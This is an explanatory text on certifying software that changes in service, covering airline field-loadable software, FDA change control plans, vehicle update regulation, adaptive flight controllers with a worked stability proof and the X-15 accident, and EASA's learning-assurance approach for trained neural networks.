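Field-loadable software is software that maintenance staff can install without removing the equipment from the aircraft. ARINC's *Guidance for the Management of Field Loadable Software* (2022) treats some of it as an aircraft part that airlines manage separately from the hardware. The FAA expects protection against corrupted or partial loads, a part number that staff can check after loading, and safeguards against starting a load in flight. These measures make it easier to install an approved version, but they don't allow the airline to alter it. The airline may install only approved part numbers, each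 on the hardware it is approved for.

An airline can change user-modifiable software without asking the authority, for example to rearrange a maintenance report. The Forum for Aeronautical Software says data qualify as user-modifiable only if changing them cannot harm safety, operational capabilities, crew workload, the fixed software or the mechanisms that protect it. Developers cannot predict what each airline will write, so they have to show in advance that the rest of the system stays safe whatever the modifiable part contains. A proof of partitioning could support this claim, because it covers every program that might run inside the partition.

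### Planned changes to medical devices

Medical regulators review many products that their makers expect to retrain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without a new application for each. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts. Suppose a program checks photographs for skin cancer, and its maker wants to retrain it for new cameras. The description of modifications would specify this change and the performance required of the new version. The modification protocol would explain how to collect data and how to retrain, test and release the program, with the criteria for passing set in advance. The impact assessment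 would weigh the benefits and risks of the change. The FDA recommends testing on data that was not used to develop the model, generally from several sites that supplied none of its training data.

A plan must describe specific changes and cannot be a general permission to improve the device. The maker must follow the authorised protocol. A significant change outside the plan needs a new submission. A change in the device's intended use, such as using the skin program to diagnose eye disease, generally needs one too.

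Another rule limits gradual drift. Many makers obtain clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised.

The recommendations in the current edition of the guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), include the same three parts. The guidance also covers labelling, quality-system duties and the cases in which a change still needs a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk's summary for a law firm, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

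Few makers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Dabek and colleagues found them in 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and could not identify why more makers don't use the plans.

The 2024 guidance also covers updates that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. For these updates, the agency reviews the procedure for producing and testing new versions, but no person has to review each version, so the quality of the tests matters even more. If each update that is slightly too inaccurate has a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others, and the software generates 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

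### Software updates for vehicles

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates in countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It took effect on 22 January 2021 (UNECE, *UN Regulation No 156*, 2021). Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, said it was meant to ensure that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with the type approval.

The FDA reviews a list of planned changes to one device, whereas Regulation 156 focuses on how a carmaker manages all its updates. An authority audits and certifies the carmaker's system for managing them. The carmaker must then assess whether each update affects the existing approval. A new map display probably would not, but a change in how strongly the car assists the steering might, in which case the carmaker would have to apply for an extension. The software vendor itemis notes that the regulation covers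 updates installed by cable in a workshop as well as those sent over the air.

Carmakers track software versions with an identifier called an RXSWIN. The testing company UL gives the example of steering, which UN Regulation 79 covers. The identifier begins with "RX79" and continues with the carmaker's number for that version. If an update fails, the carmaker must be able to restore the previous state.

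Regulators are still working out how to combine updates with approvals designed for new vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a May 2026 proposal to let carmakers seek separate approvals for the software in new vehicles and in those already on the road. According to the site, Germany also proposed that a single authority both certify a carmaker's update system and approve the vehicle, after reporting problems when two authorities split these tasks. British commenters warned of "huge consequences" for carmakers that work with several authorities.

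### Versions that nobody has reviewed

When a carmaker sends out an update or an airline loads new software, one fixed version replaces another. Engineers can identify the new version, compare it with the old one and decide what to test before anyone depends on it. Online learning, however, changes the program while it is in use.

Suppose the protection function adjusted its own threshold ten times a second. A ten-hour flight could produce 360,000 settings, all under the part number of the one version the authority approved. If the threshold stayed between 12 and 15, the proven limit on the correction would still hold, but the flight tests used fixed thresholds and would not show what happens when the threshold moves during a manoeuvre. A neural network might adjust thousands of parameters at once, with no verified range for their combined effect.

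Wilkinson and colleagues noted in 2016 that industrial plants and missiles already used systems that adapt in operation, but civil aviation did not. If an airline used such systems, each aircraft would learn from its own flights, so a fleet of 100 that began with identical software could soon be running 100 different programs.

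## Proofs about software that keeps learning in service

Nobody can review 360,000 settings from a single flight, but engineers may be able to prove properties of the rule that produces them. A proof that covers every setting the rule can reach applies to every aircraft in a fleet, even if each one learns something different. Control engineers have studied such proofs for decades, mostly for controllers that adjust a few numbers. The mathematics is sound, but real aircraft do not meet all of its assumptions.

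### How much the software may change

Many flight controllers behave differently at different speeds without learning anything. A controller multiplies a measured error by a number, called a gain, to decide how strongly to correct it. In gain scheduling, engineers choose the gains on the ground for many combinations of speed, altitude and aircraft configuration, and the program looks them up in a table. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, notes that at any one flight condition this is an ordinary fixed controller, which engineers can test in well-established ways. Wilkinson and colleagues left gain scheduling out of their detailed analysis because the standard methods of DO-178C can handle it.

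A table cannot cover every way a wing might be damaged. In parameter adaptation, the controller's equations stay fixed, but the program changes the numbers in them according to how the aircraft responds. One common method, model reference adaptive control, uses a reference model, a few equations that describe the desired response. The program compares the aircraft's response with the model's and changes the gains to reduce the difference.

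Open-ended learning can also change the program's structure. Some neural networks add neurons during operation, and some programs rewrite part of their own code. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a network that grows without limit could become too large to compute its output in time. They excluded self-modifying code and genetic algorithms, which produce new solutions by random variation and selection, because both seemed extremely difficult to model. A proof needs a model, so most of the useful results concern parameter adaptation.

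### A learning rule with a stability proof

Let *x* be the rate at which an aircraft pitches up or down, and let *x*′ be how fast that rate changes. Suppose the aircraft obeys

x′ = ax + u

where *u* is the controller's command and *a* is a number that the designers do not know. If *a* is positive, the aircraft is unstable on its own, and any small pitching motion grows. The reference model is

m′ = −m + r

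where *r* is the pilot's command. If the pilot holds *r* steady, *m* settles smoothly at that value.

The controller uses u = −kx + r, which turns the aircraft's equation into x′ = (a − k)x + r. This matches the reference model exactly when the gain *k* equals a + 1. Call this ideal gain k*. If *a* is 2, k* is 3, but the program cannot calculate k* without knowing *a*. It instead measures the error e = x − m and changes the gain by the rule

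k′ = g·e·x

where the constant *g* sets the speed of learning. If the aircraft is pitching up faster than the model, *e* and *x* are both positive, so *k* rises and the controller pushes back harder.

The proof uses a method named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It defines a quantity that measures how far the system is from perfect behaviour, and shows that this quantity never increases. Here it is

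V = e²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g)

Subtracting the model's equation from the aircraft's gives e′ = (a − k)x + m. Since a = k* − 1, this is the same as e′ = −e − (k − k*)x. The rate of change of *V* is then

V′ = e·e′ + (k − k*)·k′/g
= −e² − (k − k*)·e·x + (k − k*)·e·x
= −e²

The designers chose this learning rule so that the terms containing the unknown k* cancel. Since −e² is never positive, *V* never increases. If *a* is 2, *g* is 1, *k* starts at 0 and the aircraft and model start together, *V* starts at 4.5. The error therefore never exceeds 3 in either direction, and *k* stays between 0 and 6. These limits hold for every command the pilot might give and all of the infinitely many gains the program might reach.

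The error also tends to zero if the pilot's commands are bounded. *V* can lose at most 4.5 in total, so the area under the graph of e² is at most 4.5, however long the flight lasts. The area could stay finite without *e* tending to zero only if *e* kept producing ever narrower spikes. Bounded commands rule this out because they limit how fast *e* can change.

### Where the proof stops

The gain need not reach its ideal value. Suppose the pilot commands nothing, so that *r* and *m* are zero, and a gust sets *x* to 1 while *k* is still 0. With *a* = 2 and *g* = 1, *x* grows to about 2.24 before *k* is high enough to bring it down. As *x* returns to zero, *k* settles at about 4.24 rather than the ideal 3, because learning stops when the error is gone.

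The proof also permits large errors along the way. If *a* is 10, the error from the same gust grows about tenfold before the controller starts to reduce it, and a real aircraft might stall or break up first. Raising *g* to 100 would limit the peak to about 1.4, but fast learning looks attractive here only because the equations omit its dangers.

One thing the proof omits is a lasting disturbance. If a slightly bent control surface constantly adds 1 to *x*′, the calculation gives V′ = −e² + e, which is positive whenever the error is between 0 and 1, so *V* can grow. With no command from the pilot, the learning rule becomes k′ = x². The disturbance keeps *x* from settling at zero, so *k* keeps rising. Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, calls this effect parameter drift.

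Drift is hard to notice because *x* gets smaller as the gain rises, so the controller seems to be improving. But the equations also assume that the elevator acts instantly. The real elevator responds after a delay, and the higher the gain, the less delay the system can tolerate before late corrections feed an oscillation. The table shows approximate values for *a* = 2 and *g* = 1.

| Time under the constant push | Gain *k* | Longest tolerable delay |
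|---|---|---|
| None, with *k* at its ideal value | 3 | 0.38 seconds |
| 1 hour | 24 | 0.06 seconds |
| 2 hours | 30 | 0.05 seconds |
| 10 hours | 50 | 0.03 seconds |

If the elevator responds a twentieth of a second late, the aircraft flies well for about two hours and then begins to oscillate. Because x² is positive whichever way the aircraft pitches, the oscillation drives the gain up faster and makes the instability worse.

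Engineers can prevent drift, but the limits they impose have drawbacks. They might stop the learning whenever the error is below 0.5, in which case the gain settles at 4 but an error of 0.5 remains. They might instead forbid gains above 6, but then if damage raises *a* to 7, no permitted gain can stabilise the aircraft. Nguyen describes this as a fundamental trade-off, in which limits on the parameters make the controller more robust but less accurate in following commands.

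Wilkinson and colleagues had some hope for L1 adaptive control, which separates the speed of learning from robustness so that designers can have both, within the limits of the hardware. But two years later, Nguyen wrote that the lack of practical tools for analysing stability was perhaps one of the biggest barriers to adaptive systems.

### Controllers with many parameters

The example has one unknown number, whereas realistic controllers have dozens. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, explains that these controllers often have more parameters than the aircraft has independent ways of moving. Many different sets of values may then work about equally well in the conditions met so far, and the starting values determine which set the program finds. Engineers cannot fix this by always starting from the same point, because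 a pilot may switch on the learning in mid-flight or the computer may restart.

A program needs at least six independent sets of measurements to determine six unknown weights. Two accelerometers on the same wing may give nearly the same readings, so the program has less information than it appears to have. Once the controller is working well, the commands barely change, and the program may start to fit its parameters to sensor noise. Adding small, deliberate variations to the commands keeps the learning accurate but makes the flight less smooth. Jacklin and colleagues consider such fixes very difficult to verify by analysis.

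Another problem is that the program may have only a few seconds to learn after sudden damage, and Jacklin notes that a Lyapunov proof guarantees eventual stability but sets no time limit for reaching it. The proof also gives no measure of how close the system is to instability. For fixed controllers, engineers use the gain margin, the factor by which the gain could rise before the system became unstable, but this has little meaning when the gain keeps changing. Jacklin adds that certification officials may not put much faith in a proof that only specialists can follow.

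### The X-15 and its adaptive controller

The MH-96, flown on the X-15 rocket plane, has the most instructive flight record of any adaptive controller. The three X-15s made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, climbing to heights where their control surfaces had almost no air to push against and then re-entering the atmosphere at several times the speed of sound. The pilot selected the control gains on two of the aircraft, while the MH-96 adjusted them automatically on the third, the X-15-3.

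NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the aircraft's control system, the MH-96, worked. The system raised each gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, which indicated that it was close to instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. This kept the gain near the highest usable value without measuring speed or air density. In 65 flights, the aircraft responded almost identically in nearly all aerodynamic conditions, and the designers had not needed accurate aerodynamic data. But the pilot's own commands sometimes reduced the gain at a bad moment. At other times, the gain rose past the stable limit and the aircraft's motions grew.

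On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 crashed and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor began to disturb the aircraft's electrical system and continued for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on. The aircraft slowly turned sideways to its direction of travel while Adams used an attitude display in a rarely selected mode, probably reading it as if it were in its normal mode. Ground controllers repeatedly told him that the flight looked good.

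The aircraft went into a spin, came out of it after three turns and entered an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. A surface at its speed limit reaches the commanded position late, like the delayed elevator in the example, so each correction overshoots and prompts another. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began.

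Barshi and colleagues conclude that loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams could probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. They also point to causes besides the controller. The arcing started the accident, nobody had tested the experiment for flight conditions, and the ground controllers could have aborted the mission. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, identify the accident as the only one in aerospace to kill crew aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control. But this record is weak evidence about safety, since so few crewed vehicles have had such controllers.

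The MH-96 had no stability proof of the modern kind. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the X-15 and represented the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The aircraft lost control with the MH-96, but it recovered and completed the manoeuvre with a "provably correct" replacement, whose proof allows for weakened controls and for limits on how far they can move. Dydek and colleagues wrote that with modern controllers every X-15 flight would have ended safely.

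The simulation does not support such a broad claim. The 80% loss was an assumption, and the simulated aircraft never came out of its spin, whereas the real one did. A better controller might well have avoided the final oscillation, but no proof about the controller could have corrected the display or the reassurances from the ground.

NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the adaptive controller chosen for the Space Launch System, the agency's large rocket, uses concepts from the X-15.

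### Neural networks on an F-15

NASA later developed a neural network controller for an F-15 research aircraft. The network added its own commands to those of a conventional controller to help the pilot if a control surface failed or the aircraft was damaged. Engineers therefore have a familiar controller to analyse, but they still have to show that the two work safely together.

Jacklin describes the Confidence Tool, which NASA developed to monitor such networks. It uses a statistical model of the learning process to estimate, during flight, how far to trust the network's current output, but it does not prove that the output is reliable. The method began as a check on networks that had finished learning, and its developers then extended it to networks that learn in service.

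The proof above does not exclude pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections come slightly too late and reinforce the motion they are meant to stop. Nguyen reports that NASA's IFCS programme on intelligent flight control encountered them in the mid-2000s. The proof shows that *x* stays close to *m* whatever the pilot does, but if the pilot's commands make *m* swing more and more widely, the aircraft will do the same. Including the pilot in the proof would require a mathematical model of how people react, and pilots also adapt to the aircraft while it adapts to them.

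### The certification gaps

According to Nguyen, nobody had certified adaptive flight control software for commercial airspace by 2018. Some developers argue that the existing standard is no obstacle. Jacklin and colleagues cite one such argument, that a learning program always behaves the same way if it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs. This is true of the pitch controller, whose rule contains no randomness. But to predict the right output for a test, testers need to know everything the program has learned so far, and Wilkinson and colleagues point out that they generally do not.

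Jacklin grouped the demands of DO-178B into 25 topics and judged most of them, such as configuration records and source code, to be no harder for adaptive software. The six harder topics are performance requirements, software requirements, the verification plan, test cases, life-cycle data and the overall certification plan. A developer can write all of these documents, Jacklin concedes, but the standard gives no measure of whether they are good enough, and there is no earlier approval to compare them with.

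Requirements for adaptive software are hard to write because designers want to use it in situations they cannot fully describe. Backup systems are also a problem. Two learning programs that are both working correctly may reach the same goal in different ways, so a difference between their outputs does not necessarily indicate a fault.

Jacklin's main remedy is better simulation. Simulating every combination of parameter values is impractical, so NASA developed a tool called RASCLE that searches in the direction where stability falls fastest. Jacklin also suggests testing learning rules on invented aircraft for which engineers know the right answer, and giving the software narrower tasks. Approval might be easier if the pilot had to switch the function on, as with a wings-level button that the aircraft maker Cirrus had introduced in an autopilot.

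The next two studies were broader. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) categorised adaptive controllers and artificial intelligence algorithms and identified the certification gaps for each. In FAA-sponsored work, Wilkinson and colleagues also found adaptive systems too varied to judge as a group. They analysed one representative flight controller and proposed five safety objectives, which might apply to the pitch example as follows.

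| Safety objective | Possible application to the pitch controller |
|---|---|
| Ensure during development that learning is stable and converges | Extend the proof to cover stated delays and disturbances, with *k* kept between 0 and 6 |
| Ensure that this remains true in flight | Monitor the gain, the error and the computing time, and return to a fixed gain if one exceeds its limit |
| Let the adaptive controller act only when appropriate | Engage it only after a sign of damage |
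| Avoid dangerous jolts when it switches on or off | Blend gradually between the fixed and the learned gain |
| Prevent it from learning from noise | Stop changing *k* while the error is small |

Jacklin and Wilkinson's team disagree about how much to expect from proof. Jacklin thought it quite possible that Lyapunov analysis would never give the assurance that certification needs, and regarded realistic simulation as the most likely alternative. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of testing can't be overcome unless analysis guides it, and wanted regulators to give more credit for proofs and less for tests. But Jacklin's objection also applies to simulation, because a simulator that leaves out a delay will miss the resulting oscillation, just as a proof that leaves it out will. The more promising course is to restrict the controller until a proof is manageable, and then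 use simulation and flight tests to look for errors in the proof's assumptions.

Wilkinson and colleagues believed that this could be done within the existing regulations, but they also listed missing techniques. Engineers would need a way to divide the learned states into a manageable number of groups, so that one test could represent a whole group. They would also need a counterpart to structural coverage that measures how much of the range of learned states the tests have explored. Dividing the states is feasible for a single gain between 0 and 6, but much harder for dozens of interacting parameters. The team also ran out of resources before it could check every DO-178C objective against its example, so its conclusion that the existing regulations are adequate is provisional.

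### Moving part of certification to run time

Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, treats adaptive systems as an extreme case of a wider trend in which developers settle the final form of flight software later and later. He argues that if part of the design now happens during flight, part of the assurance should happen then too.

Rushby starts from the premise that DO-178B concerns correctness rather than safety. The standard ensures that software matches a description that engineers have already analysed for hazards, but learning software has no final description to match. Rushby proposes that developers instead write a safety case, which states explicit claims about safety and gives the arguments and evidence for them. The argument is that the system satisfies a claim if certain assumptions hold, and a monitor checks those assumptions in flight.

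Checking ordinary software requirements would be less useful, because each one covers too small a part of the system. Rushby's example is an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines in February 2005 while some of its tanks were critically low on fuel. Both fuel computers had faults, and the system gave control to the one it rated healthier, which could not send data. The backups stayed off because the computers had not reported that both had failed. Each component might have met its own requirements even though the engines ran out of fuel.

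For the pitch controller, the assumptions might be that the elevator responds within 0.2 seconds, that *a* is at most 2 and that no lasting push exceeds a certain strength. A monitor could time the elevator directly, but it would have to infer from the aircraft's motion whether the other two assumptions hold, and a strong push and a change in *a* can look alike for a while. Rushby acknowledges that some assumptions are hard to sense. A warning helps only if it comes early enough for a safe alternative to take over.

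In the more ambitious version of the proposal, software would construct a new controller in flight. It would treat the task as a game against the environment and search for a strategy that keeps the aircraft safe whatever the environment does. It might begin with a safe default and improve on it as time allowed. The authority would approve the models and the construction method in advance, without seeing the resulting controllers. Some methods could also produce a proof for each controller, and a small checker could verify that proof before the controller took effect.

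Rushby presented these ideas in the first year of a three-year project, as a plan rather than a result. He noted that adaptive control would be harder than planning or fault diagnosis because it mixes continuous motion with discrete decisions. Damage makes it harder still, because the proof would rest on a model of the aircraft, and an aircraft that has lost part of a wing may no longer match any model the authority approved.

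## How regulators treat a trained network that no longer learns

Engineers can train a neural network on the ground, fix its parameters and install it like any other program, so that every aircraft in the fleet runs the same version. The frozen network cannot change in service, and the certification authority can inspect the exact parameters the aircraft will use. But a training algorithm set those parameters, and much of the evidence that DO-178C calls for concerns a design written by people.

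### Where the DO-178C chain breaks

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, lists fuel measurement among the possible uses of machine learning in aviation. Suppose a tank has four probes that measure the depth of the fuel. When the aircraft tilts, the fuel runs to one side, so its mass depends in a complicated way on the four depths, the pitch and the roll. Instead of working out a formula, engineers measure many examples on a test rig and train a small network on them. The network has six inputs, eight units called neurons and one output, the estimated mass. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results to a constant and applies a fixed curve called tanh. The main part of the program might look like this:

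```
for (j = 0; j < 8; j++) {
    s = b[j];
    for (i = 0; i < 6; i++) s = s + w[j][i] * x[i];
    h[j] = tanh(s);
}
```

Including the output, the network has 65 trained numbers.

The high-level requirement might be that the estimate is within 100 kilograms of the true mass. The low-level requirements can specify the loops but not the 65 numbers, because training sets those. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour emerges from training rather than from written requirements, and that people cannot interpret the weights well enough to trace them. If the engineers retrained the network from different random starting values, they would probably get different weights but nearly the same estimates.

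The data take over much of the role of the requirements. If the rig never tilted a nearly empty tank steeply to the left, nothing determines what the network should estimate in that position, but it will still produce a number. This gap has the same effect as a missing requirement, but nobody would find it by reading the requirements.

Structural coverage would not reveal it either. Any single input runs every statement above and makes both loop conditions true and then false. Each decision has only one condition, so the same run also satisfies MC/DC, leaving aside the library routine for tanh. Coverage would be just as complete if all the weights were zero. Bezzecchi and colleagues also point out that one test case can give a neural network 100% coverage.

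The frozen fuel network gives the same estimate every time it receives the same six inputs. The difficulty is that, for most inputs, nobody has checked whether the estimate is right. Some accounts overstate the problem by treating such networks as non-deterministic. EUROCAE's page for its AI working group refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) says that a trained network does not satisfy DO-178C's assumption of deterministic behaviour.

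The code that runs the network is ordinary software, so the usual methods work on it. Reviewers can check the loops, testers can run them on the target computer, and an abstract interpreter can check for overflow and bad array accesses. Because the loops make the same number of passes for any input, the longest running time is easier to bound than for many programs. The weights can go into the configuration index with a checksum, like any other data. Regulators therefore want to keep DO-178C for the code and add a separate process for the training.

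### Learning assurance

EASA calls this process learning assurance and worked out its foundations with the avionics company Daedalean in a report on neural networks. The definition of learning assurance closely follows that of development assurance, but concerns errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and work well enough on new and disturbed inputs.

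Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance uses two Vs side by side, forming a W. The team trains a model and verifies it in the first V, then turns that model into aircraft software and verifies the software in the second.

The work begins with requirements and an operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the network is meant to operate. For the fuel network, the domain might be a pitch between −5 and 15 degrees, a roll of up to 30 degrees either way, and certain fuel types and temperatures. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest draft guidance, the agency treats the domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers cannot trace an estimate to a rule, but they can confirm that its inputs were within the declared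 conditions. This is a weak substitute, since an estimate can be wrong even when its inputs are within the domain.

The team then collects data and divides them into three sets: a training set to adjust the weights, a validation set to choose between versions (for instance, with eight or twelve neurons), and a test set kept aside for the final check. EASA's objectives also require the team to verify that the data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled. Testing will not reveal some labelling errors. If the rig's scale reads 2% low, the network will learn to estimate 2% low, and a test set from the same rig will contain the same error.

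EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the domain into small boxes and looking at how much data each contains (*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, 2026). Dividing each of the fuel network's six inputs into ten ranges gives a million boxes, which a team might fill. But a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, which gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ boxes. Cofer asks whether engineers could measure completeness in scenarios instead of pixels, for example by weather, time of day and type of runway. They would then have to know which features of a scene affect the network's output, and the output may depend on one that nobody listed.

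During training, the team records how it produced each version of the model, from the raw data to the final weights. It has to qualify the training software only if it claims credit for that software's reliability. EASA prefers applicants to rely on the training software as little as possible and to concentrate on the finished model, much as they already concentrate on a compiler's output.

Verifying the trained model includes searching for unintended behaviour, which Cofer divides into three parts. These might apply to the fuel network as follows.

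- **Generalisation** concerns inputs between the training examples, such as a pitch of 7.5 degrees when the examples have 7 and 8.
- **Stability** concerns small disturbances, such as a probe that reads one millimetre too high.
- **Robustness** concerns inputs near the edge of the domain, such as a roll of 30 degrees.

Tests can only sample these cases. EASA and Collins Aerospace jointly studied whether formal methods could prove some of these properties for whole ranges of inputs.

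### How many samples a bound needs

EASA's objective LM-04 calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how often the network will be wrong on new inputs. For example, a team might have to show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the network's estimates are off by more than 100 kilograms.

The 3/T rule for failure rates also works with samples in place of hours. If the true error rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing no error in *n* independent samples would be 0.99999ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 299,600. The team therefore needs about 300,000 error-free samples to make its claim with 95% confidence. If one error occurs, it needs about 474,000 samples.

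The result is a rate per estimate, whereas a safety assessment uses rates per flight hour. A network that makes ten estimates a second makes 36,000 an hour, so at 1 error in 100,000 estimates it would be wrong about once every 2.8 hours on average. This may be harmless if the display averages many estimates, but an error rate of 10⁻⁵ per estimate is not equivalent to the target of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a major failure condition.

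The test set has to be separate from the training set because training chooses the weights to fit the training set. If each of the 65 weights takes up 32 bits, training selects one of 2²⁰⁸⁰ possible networks. Any network that is wrong more often than 1 time in 100,000 has a chance of at most e^(−*n*/100,000) of making no errors on *n* examples. The chance that at least one such network makes no errors is therefore at most 2²⁰⁸⁰ × e^(−*n*/100,000), and the team needs about 144 million examples to bring this below 5%. For a network with a million weights, the same calculation gives about 2.2 trillion examples. Tighter bounds exist, but using a separate test set is much simpler.

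A test set loses some of its value when a team reuses it. If engineers try 20 versions on the same samples and keep one that passes, they need about 600,000 samples rather than 300,000 for the same confidence. A team that retrains its network every year needs new test data or a much larger initial set.

The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent, which is often untrue of recorded data. For a network that finds runways in camera images, 300,000 frames could come from less than three hours of video at 30 frames a second. Those frames might come from only 100 landing approaches, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. If the network tends to be right or wrong for a whole approach, the team has closer to 100 samples than 300,000. A hundred approaches without an error show only that the network fails on fewer than about 3% of approaches.

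It is even harder to show that the test images represent the conditions in service. Suppose 1% of the images in service show snow-covered runways, and the network gets 1 in 100 of these wrong. Its overall error rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit. If the team filmed only in summer, it could test 300,000 images without seeing an error. Even if it included the right share of snow, it would have only 3,000 snowy images, enough to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 in those conditions. The team also has no formula for detecting that it left out a condition such as snow. The conditions may also change after approval, for example when an airline begins flying to new airports.

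EASA knows that its objectives demand more than the available methods can deliver. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes MLEAP, a two-year research project in which Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis looked for concrete ways to show compliance. The project studied generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness, topics that EASA (2026) considers central to making AI assurance practicable.

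### Matching the embedded model to the trained one

Engineers train networks on powerful computers, but the aircraft's computer may be slower and may store numbers in fewer bits. The embedded network will then give slightly different answers from the one the team verified. The team could repeat every test on the aircraft's computer, or it could work out exactly what the training software does and reproduce it there. The second option takes a great deal of work and has to be redone for each new version of the training software. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that requires neither.

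A description of the trained model sits between the two halves of the W-shaped development process. It specifies every operation unambiguously and omits whatever matters only for training. Programmers implement this description, and the team then calculates how far the embedded model may differ from the trained one without breaking a requirement.

For any test sample, the embedded model's error is at most the trained model's error plus the difference between the two models' outputs. If the fuel network's largest test error was 92 kilograms and the limit is 100, the embedded version's estimates may differ from the trained version's by up to 8 kilograms. If the tank holds 10,240 kilograms and the aircraft's computer stores the estimate in eight bits, the estimate can take only 256 values, 40 kilograms apart, and rounding alone can change it by up to 20 kilograms. With 16 bits, the values are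 about 0.16 kilograms apart, which leaves most of the 8-kilogram margin for rounding inside the network.

A network that sorts inputs into classes needs a different check, because it picks the class with the highest score. If the scores for "runway" and "taxiway" are 4.10 and 4.05, and the implementation can change each by 0.03, their order can reverse. The team therefore has to count such near-ties as possible errors when it calculates the embedded model's accuracy.

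How much the models differ depends on how much the description specifies. Valot and colleagues define four levels.

| Level | What the description specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical functions | Sums and products of exact real numbers |
| SL1 | The format of the numbers | In signed 8-bit integers, 127 + 1 does not fit |
| SL2 | The order of every operation | In 64-bit arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 is 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) is 0 |
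| SL3 | Which part of the hardware does each operation, and how it rounds | A processor can round once after multiplying and adding, or after each step |

At SL3, the embedded model matches the trained one bit for bit. Each higher level takes more effort to achieve but uses up less of the error margin. Valot and colleagues report that in industrial cases the embedded models could keep the required properties, even with less precise numbers. But they compare the two models only on the test data, so they would miss a difference that appears only on other inputs. The method extends the evidence about the trained model to the model on the aircraft, so any gaps in that evidence remain.

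### EASA's proposals

EASA wrote its guidance first and expects products to follow it. It classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the system assists a person who makes every decision. At Level 2, it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3, it acts with little or no human involvement. These levels are separate from assurance levels. A network that only displays a fuel estimate is at Level 1, but the safety assessment has to consider that a badly wrong estimate could help cause the engines to run out of fuel.

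EASA's 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, covers Levels 1 and 2. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning (from examples with known answers), and it will not accept networks in items at assurance level A or B. A network cannot get a lower assurance level just because it is a small part of a larger system.

The concept paper also requires explainability. Engineers need to understand the network well enough to debug it and justify its behaviour, while pilots need information that helps them judge its output in time to act. If engineers cannot fully understand the network, EASA expects additional safety measures. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, arguing that systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for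 safety-critical use. Taken literally, this would rule out most sizeable neural networks.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that moves these ideas towards formal rules. EASA wrote it in response to the European Union's AI Act and intends it to apply across aviation. The agency told Halldale that under the proposal "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Manufacturers may retrain a model offline and release it through a controlled change process, but they must monitor its performance in service.

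A retrained network is thus another fixed version, and the team has to verify the whole model again. When engineers changed the threshold of the angle-of-attack protection function, its contract let them keep the other proofs. But retraining the fuel network to improve its estimates in cold weather can change all 65 numbers and make the estimates worse in warm weather.

120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a website for drone operators, reports that the proposal excludes online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. In DO-178C terms, this would rule out level A but not necessarily level B, whereas the concept paper excludes both. The article also describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, to link the general framework to the existing rules for aircraft, operations and air traffic management. EASA's list of proposals, *Notices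 of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, did not yet include it at the end of May.

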